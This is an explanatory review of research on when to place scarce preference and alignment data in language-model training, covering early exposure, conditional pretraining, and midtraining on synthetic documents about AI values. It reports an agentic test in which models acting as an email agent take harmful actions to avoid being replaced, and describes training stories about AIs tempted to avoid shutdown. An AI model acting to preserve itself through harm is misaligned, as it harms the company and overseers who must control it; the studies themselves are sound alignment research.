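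In one test, the target set was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music. The team included none, some or all of it in pretraining, where models saw it at most once. They then trained every model on the whole set until its loss on new music stopped improving. At that point, the amount of music in pretraining had made almost no difference to the loss. But after the models had then trained on chemistry, those that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music.

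The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total. To remove this difference, the team ran a second test in which every model made one pass over the music. A fraction $\lambda$ of the set went into pretraining and the rest into the second stage. Immediately after the second stage, the model with $\lambda = 0$, which had seen no music in pretraining, did best. But after training on chemistry, models that had seen some of the music early did better than that model.

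This second test is the cleanest comparison of early and late use of the same scarce data. Saving all the scarce data for the last stage looks best if nobody will train the model again, but if customers will fine-tune it, using some of the data earlier is worthwhile even if immediate performance drops slightly. The same may be true if the developer plans to follow preference training with reinforcement learning, but Feng and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

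Early exposure also improved the trade-off between old and new skills across a wide range of training settings, in all four combinations of target and later task. Results were similar at 1 billion parameters. Dropout helped further, as did replaying 1% general text during the target stage, although replay did less to preserve the target skill in the larger models.

### How early exposure could protect a skill

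Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network. Its strength on any feature of the input is the product of two weights, one from each layer. Take a feature that occurs only in the target data, where its correct strength is $\beta$, and let the target data make up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining. If the two weights start out equal and training follows the gradient of the squared error, their product $p$ changes at the rate

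$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\alpha\,p\,(\beta - p)$$

in suitable units of time. Growth is proportional to $p$ itself, so a feature at zero stays at zero.

Without early exposure, $\alpha$ is zero and the model doesn't develop a separate feature for the target skill during pretraining. Training in the target stage can then lower the loss only by changing features that other tasks also use, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes. With early exposure, the model does develop a separate feature. Data on other subjects doesn't activate it, so training on that data leaves it unchanged.

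The weights of real networks don't start at exactly zero, so a long enough target stage could still develop the feature without early exposure. Early exposure may also not be enough. According to the equation, a share a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to produce the same growth, so a tiny preference set spread thinly over pretraining might never develop a feature of its own.

### Preference feedback from the start of pretraining

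In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used preferences during pretraining to try to make models avoid offensive text, personal information and badly formatted Python. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens and used automatic tools to score every sentence or line of code.

Conditional training was the most successful of their five methods. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text, according to its score, and later prompts the model with the "good" marker. The model still learns from bad text but also learns to distinguish it from good text. The average score for offensive output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training.

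The team compared this with ordinary pretraining followed by feedback at the end, using the same tokens in the same order. The table shows scores for leaking personal information, where lower is better.

| When the model received feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% of tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 0.0023 |

Models trained with feedback throughout were also more resistant to prompts designed to make them misbehave. On personal information, their score after ten rounds of attack matched the fine-tuned models' score after one.

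But the feedback in this experiment wasn't scarce. The tools scored the entire corpus, so the model trained with feedback throughout received ten times as much as the model that got it only in the last tenth of training. Korbak and colleagues link the improvement to the amount of feedback, but their design can't separate the effect of amount from that of timing. The markers might still be useful for a small preference set. A developer could include both preferred and rejected answers in pretraining, marked accordingly. With the ordinary loss, the model would learn to imitate the rejected answers too.

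A later experiment suggests that starting at the beginning isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers. Some models trained on this data from the start, while others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run.

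With ordinary text generation, the later starts gave the safest models. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the 20% start worked best. Starting at once was best only with a search method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content. That method depends on the model having learned a reliable warning tag, and starting at once gave the model more training on that tag.

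The amount of safety data also differed here, because a model that starts using it at 60% of training trains on it for only 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest, so quantity can't fully explain the differences between models. Most of this data came from automatically rewritten web pages, so it is far more plentiful than careful human examples.

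### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Data about values can take forms other than model answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), a project led by Geodesic Research, used synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AI systems. In each document, an AI resists a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and the text explains why.

The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then ran a midtraining stage on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of both stages. To measure alignment, the team asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. Adding the synthetic documents cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Removing most existing text about AI, without adding the documents, cut it only to 31%.

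All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen the documents chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The effect evidently lasted through a fairly large amount of later training.

The team also varied when the documents appeared. One version was trained on them only during midtraining, and another only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end, half synthetic documents and half replay. Both used about 500 million tokens of documents, roughly a tenth as many as the version trained on them throughout. Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect when they appeared later. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2%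 for the one trained on them only at the end. A short, concentrated stage at the end of pretraining therefore gave nearly all of the benefit with much less data.

The experiment provides limited evidence about schedules. No model received the same lessons as chat examples after pretraining, so the documents' advantage may come from their content more than from their early position. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, so the documents supplied content that post-training lacked. The team wrote the documents from the test scenarios, about 2,800 for each, though bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook that the documents didn't cover.

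Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points and didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

### The same documents before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added that missing stage. The researchers, again led by Tomek Korbak, started with copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on math, code and other reasoning questions, with no safety training.

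The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents.

| Test | Good documents compared with bad ones | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenarios | better | good documents helped, bad ones did harm |
| Conversations | about the same on most tests | both kinds the same or better |
| Agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools or writes code | no significant difference overall | no significant difference overall |

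On one conversation test, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on stories of good behaviour. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. Scores on most conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning, which had more effect than the choice of documents outside the multiple-choice scenarios.

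This result casts serious doubt on the hope that early data permanently sets a model's values. But it doesn't contradict all of the earlier results, since the multiple-choice scores still differed in the expected direction. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of document might work better, and that introducing documents earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect. None of the copies received examples of good behaviour afterwards, so the test provides little evidence about using documents and examples together.

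### Explanations before behavioural examples

The strongest results for early data about values come from such a combination. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

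A toy experiment shows that the documents can change how a model generalizes from the same fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations expressing tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to support for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

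A small preference set is ambiguous in the same way. Five thousand short answers could teach a model to be brief with everyone, or to give busy users what they need. Explaining to the model beforehand why the answers are short might settle which lesson it learns, but moving the examples to the end of training doesn't.

In a more serious test, models acted as a company's email agent, learned they might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations. Training on the documents and examples together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on examples that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents without the examples was also much less effective than combining them.

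The documents came to 41 million tokens, and the team varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen 2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. At that ratio, a developer who can afford only 2,000 examples could match the result of using 80,000. The advantage can disappear when examples are plentiful. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning caught up at the largest example counts, where both methods had almost eliminated harmful actions.

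The Qwen models had already been through ordinary instruction tuning before they saw any documents, so "early" in this test means only before the behavioural examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because mentioning both together isn't enough. The team hadn't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

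Google DeepMind tried a similar recipe on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Its interpretability team reports in an informal research update that chat examples improved behaviour on all its alignment tests. Documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the gains from the examples. But the team spent many weeks on documents that damaged the model's abilities or taught it to describe the desired traits without showing them. Starting from a pretrained model that had no chat training seemed to help.

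The same team also found that mixing the new chat examples with the ordinary SFT data worked much better than training on them alone in a final stage. The final stage was more likely to make the model behave strangely, probably because the new examples covered too few kinds of requests. A narrow preference set could cause the same problem.

### Whether early values last

Results conflict on whether the effects of data introduced earlier persist through later training. Anthropic reports that training on documents about the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, and on stories about admirable AIs, improved alignment, and that the improvement survived reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, from September 2026, describes the evidence on whether such improvements survive post-training as mixed.

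Two small studies on compassion for animals suggest that later training can erase a value learned earlier. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on 3,000 documents and scored it on 26 questions about animal ethics. It reached 77%, compared with 40% for instruction tuning on the same value, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that later training on helpfulness reduced compassion, while training on code preserved it. This study used only one 8-billion-parameter model, but the pattern fits the idea that new data erases a value mainly where the two compete.

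If that is right, placing values early keeps the conflict between datasets and puts the conflicting data last, where it has the most influence. A developer who introduces preferences early would still need to repeat some of them later, or choose later data that doesn't contradict them.

### Early as well as late

Most of these experiments don't use the small set early and leave it out of the last stage.

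| Work | Early data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | the small set, mixed with web text | the small set again |
| Feng and colleagues | some or all of the small set | all of it again, or whatever remains |
| Tice and colleagues | documents about AI behaviour | ordinary conversations and preference pairs |
| Li and colleagues | documents about values | examples of the behaviour |

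They are therefore good evidence against using preference data *only* in the last stage, but much weaker evidence against *also* using it there. The main exception is Feng and colleagues' fixed-budget test, in which each example used early was left out of the second stage. In that test, saving all the examples for the second stage gave the best immediate result.

The work on values also suggests a way to avoid dividing up a scarce set. A language model can turn a few pages of reasons into millions of tokens of documents, so none of the 5,000 careful examples has to go into the early data. People would still have to check that the documents give the right reasons, because the cheese experiment shows how much a different explanation can change what a model learns from the same examples.
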